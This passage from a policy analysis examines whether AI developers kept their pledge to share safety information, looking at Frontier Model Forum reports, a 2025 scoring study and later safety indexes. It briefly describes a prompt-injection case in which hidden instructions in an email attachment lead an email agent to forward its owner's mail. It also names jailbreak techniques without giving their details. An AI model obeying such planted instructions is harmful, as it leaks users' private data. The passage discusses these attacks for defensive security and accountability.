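The pledge was to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues, which has probably not happened. Under the state laws, as Ramirez described them, information goes to authorities and the public, but companies do not have to warn one another, which is half of what the pledge was about. No federal law has replaced the pledge either. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called it a stopgap while Congress remained at an impasse. It covers internal controls and independent audits, but it is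 voluntary and has no means of enforcement, so it does not end the earlier pledge.

### What the Forum published

Academics and civil society groups cannot use the Forum's confidential channel, so they depend on what it publishes, mainly issue briefs and technical reports on good practice. According to Meserole, the Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security.

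*Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from July 2024, argues that new AI capabilities do not call for entirely new security methods, and that much of the protection comes from familiar measures such as access controls, continuous monitoring and hiring people to try to break in. A technical report from February 2026 covers how companies manage advanced cyber risks in their safety frameworks, which are their written policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

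*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published the day before the hearing, is more specific. It divides an agent into the model, the software harness around it, the environment it runs in and the outside tools it can use, and treats the security of each separately. Meserole explained that models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, but firm limits on the environment and tools can contain the damage. As a rule of thumb for risky uses, he added, no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the ability to send messages out. An email assistant with all three could open an attachment containing hidden instructions and forward its owner's emails to a stranger.

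This advice is useful to anyone who builds or studies agents, but it is too general to show whether a particular company's agent is easy to hijack. Public information about that comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported Mythos's results on hacking tests in its system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks, and Google issues a quarterly report on how attackers use AI. Meserole cited both companies' publications in his testimony. He has said he joined the Forum because he believed the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information from industry about AI capabilities and risks. The public and policymakers still rely on what each company decides to publish about the risks of its models.

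## How outsiders judged whether the pledge was kept

### The first-anniversary reviews

In July 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep their commitments. In her article for *MIT Technology Review*, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, her verdict on information sharing was "More work is needed". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that every company except Inflection replied, and that Heikkilä found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking.

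Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who later co-wrote that study, said in Heikkilä's article that relying on a body the companies fund may not fit the spirit of the pledge. He added that the Forum could still help rivals reduce risks together. Both can be true, since companies can use a closed channel to make models safer without releasing any information to the public. The Forum had not yet announced an agreement in mid-2024, so Bommasani could only discuss what it might do.

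Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* made a broader criticism at the same anniversary. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses developers for AI Lab Watch, said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He said that Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, that satisfied the wording but excluded problems such as jailbreaks. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, saw "the trappings" of responsible development but not much follow-through.

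The article does not discuss the Forum or information sharing, so it is not evidence that the companies broke this pledge. The complaint would still apply to it, because the pledge's wording also lets a company comply by doing very little.

### How the 2025 study scored the companies

In the most detailed outside assessment, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments: the original seven, the eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test based on a passage of the White House text. A company earned a point if its public documents showed that it had done what the passage described. A zero can therefore mean either that the company did not do this or that it did but published nothing about it.

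The researchers used only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because it gave companies control over their own scores. The researchers read model documentation, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find material they had missed.

Two authors separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The companies earned about half of all the points, so two people assigning points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The actual agreement was clearly better than chance, but the disagreements show that many scores depended on judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

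Four indicators cover the information-sharing pledge:

| Indicator | Companies credited | What earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 56.3% | Mostly Forum membership |
| Shares information with government | 12.5% | Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Belongs to a forum | 100% | Membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 43.8% | Forum membership, except for Stability AI |

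These percentages come from the version published in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI ethics. The text of a longer version, posted online that September, gives 43.75% for the first indicator and 37.5% for the last. The figures in the proceedings match the longer version's scoring chart, so they are probably the corrected ones.

One of these figures still looks slightly too high. In the chart, Scale AI gets a point for sharing information with other companies, but in its detailed table it doesn't, because its partnerships are commercial. Scale AI's overall score in the published article, 36.7%, matches the table. Without that point, eight of the 16 companies (50%) would pass.

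The indicators cover three of the pledge's four tests: having a forum, sharing between companies and sharing with governments. They don't cover the fourth, engaging universities and civil society. The 100% result also needs careful reading, because the indicator is called "Forum or mechanism for information sharing" but requires only that a company belong to a forum for developing standards and best practices.

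### Points for membership

The study's written standard for sharing between companies was demanding. The information had to be non-public and concern safety risks, capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards, and the main purpose of sharing it had to be safety. But all six Forum members earned the point just for belonging to the Forum, which, according to the company tables, "facilitates information-sharing among companies". IBM and Salesforce earned it by belonging to the AI Alliance, another industry group. Wang and colleagues cited no warning that one company had given another.

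Forum membership also earned all six companies the point for a forum that shares information on risks. To qualify, a forum had to limit both who could join and what members could do with sensitive information. In the tables, the explanation for five companies is that the Forum "shares information as desired", and Amazon's entry is nearly identical. The Forum limited who could join, but it did not announce its agreement on confidential sharing until three months after the study's cutoff for evidence.

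The assessors were stricter with bodies other than the Forum. They gave no company the risk-information point for belonging to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, because it was unclear whether the Consortium shared such information. Adobe got no credit for sharing with companies through C2PA, a coalition that develops labels showing where digital content came from, and Inflection got none for its work with the Partnership on AI. The assessors saw no sign that members of either group exchanged non-public information. At the end of 2024, the Forum's public record offered little more evidence of such exchanges.

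There is some reason to treat the Forum differently, since it was a small, closed group whose founders had told it to set up secure channels. But that shows only what the Forum was for. If the two points for Forum membership are removed, the scores on this commitment fall sharply:

| Company | Study's score | Without the two membership points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 50% |
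| Amazon | 75% | 25% |
| Google | 75% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% |

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would keep only the point that all 16 companies earned through the Consortium. They would then have the same score on this commitment as Apple, which scored lowest in the study overall. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep a second point for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

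The lower figures show how much of each score depends on membership. They are not corrected scores, because a company that loses the points may still have shared a great deal. Two of the six companies had published better evidence than the study used. Anthropic's confidential briefing on many-shot jailbreaking and Microsoft's warning about Crescendo both seem to meet the study's criteria for sharing with companies. Counting them would raise Anthropic's score from 50% to 75% and Microsoft's from 25% to 50%. The warnings support the companies' claim to have kept the pledge, but they are not evidence that the Forum helped, since neither company credited it.

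A company can also score well without sharing anything. The developer in the earlier example, which told no one about a prompt for getting weapons advice, would score 75% on information sharing if it belonged to the Forum.

### Sharing with governments

The study's result on sharing with governments is firmer, because companies got no credit for belonging to a group. They had to share non-public information through a lasting channel. Appearing before the Senate and selling AI services to the government did not count. Google got no point for the conferences and meetings in its progress report, because it had not made clear whether it told officials anything that wasn't public.

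Meta claimed to meet the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim, though they gave Meta points for public reporting based on the same material. The distinction is sensible because a government has no time to prepare for a danger if it learns of it only when everyone else does.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point, for agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Here too, the point was awarded for having an arrangement, without evidence of what was shared under it, but giving access to a model is much closer to disclosure than belonging to an industry body is.

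The 12.5% figure is now out of date. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed similar agreements by May 2026, so four of the 16 companies (25%) would now pass under the same rule, none of them because of the Forum.

### Why Forum members scored higher

Across all eight commitments, the six Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. Every member scored higher than every non-member. This difference alone does not show that joining the Forum makes companies keep their promises.

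Most of the members' lead comes from commitments other than membership, such as testing models and reporting the results. Each of the 30 indicators is worth about 3.3 percentage points, so the two membership points add 6.7 to a member's overall score. Without those two points, members would average about 68%, still roughly 27 points ahead.

But the members differed from the other companies before they joined. They include the leading developers of general-purpose models, for which many of the commitments were written. Adobe and Palantir are in a different business. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments made little sense for some signatories, and they partly allowed for this by awarding points automatically where a commitment did not apply. They gave Palantir, for instance, all three points for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because they did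 not consider it a frontier developer. Large developers also publish more about their models, which helps their scores in a study that counts only what companies disclose.

It is harder to tell whether Forum membership led to higher scores because all six members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Those seven averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the companies that signed in September. The researchers think the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%. That suggests signing early did not guarantee a high score, but one start-up's score is not enough to tell whether membership made the difference.

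The Forum may have helped somewhat. According to the published article, the Forum has produced technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. But those reports deal with the safety frameworks that companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, so any effect on the White House commitments would be indirect. Comparing each company's practices before and after it joined would be a better test. Amazon and Meta joined ten months after the founders, which would allow such a comparison, but the study has only one score for each company.

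### Assessments since the 2025 agreement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published more recent grades in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. All four companies, or their parents, belong to the Forum. xAI, which is not a member, received a D. The index does not grade Amazon or Microsoft.

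Forum membership does not largely determine these grades, since Meta is also a member and is far behind Anthropic. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an A-, OpenAI a B and Google DeepMind a C. Over the next seven months Google DeepMind's grade rose and the other two fell, although all three companies were Forum members and signatories to its agreement throughout.

The grades are only loosely comparable with the study's results. Each grade combines ten indicators, and the Institute uses "information sharing" to mean more than confidential warnings between rivals, so a company could improve its grade without sending another developer anything.

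The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a supporting document for the index, addresses the Forum's own channel more directly. It summarises the agreement's three categories and comments that "details on implementation and use are unclear". It was written in November 2025, eight months after the Forum announced the agreement. The Forum's progress update in February 2026 did little to clarify those details.

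No outside assessment appears to have tested whether the agreement works. An assessor would need to know whether members sent warnings promptly and whether the recipients fixed anything, and companies' public documents rarely include either piece of information.

### Whether companies should have to show evidence

Wang and colleagues accept that companies never promised to prove publicly that they were keeping the pledge. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company may have kept the others without leaving public evidence. Companies can also have good security reasons not to publish, and they may not be free to reveal what they have exchanged with a government or a rival.

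The authors defend their approach by arguing that the commitments were public and prominent, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also believe companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. These are good reasons to ask companies for evidence, but missing evidence is a stronger sign of inaction for some commitments than for others. A company that runs a bug bounty will normally publicise it, because a bounty attracts few reports if nobody knows about it, whereas a confidential warning to a competitor can work without being made public.

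Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them or tell the public how companies carried them out. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Companies could then report, after six months for example, on what they had done under each commitment and whether the commitment had changed their behaviour. That last question is important for the information-sharing pledge because Microsoft and Anthropic might have warned other developers about the jailbreaks they found even if the White House had never asked.

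The authors cite Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments as a good example of reporting, saying that it links each commitment to the company's actions. The page does this for the G7 and Seoul commitments but not for the White House ones, so it does not show how Anthropic kept this pledge.

Regular reports would have problems too. If outsiders judged companies by the number of warnings they sent, a company could send rivals dozens of trivial prompts and withhold the one that mattered. Companies would also still be describing their own conduct. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary testing would eventually have to give way to "external assessments with teeth".

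For information sharing, that could mean letting an independent auditor read the Forum's records in confidence and report publicly on whether members sent and acted on serious warnings, without having to publish any jailbreaks. The companies' joint commitment of September 2026 covers independent audits, but it is unclear whether these would include the Forum's channel.
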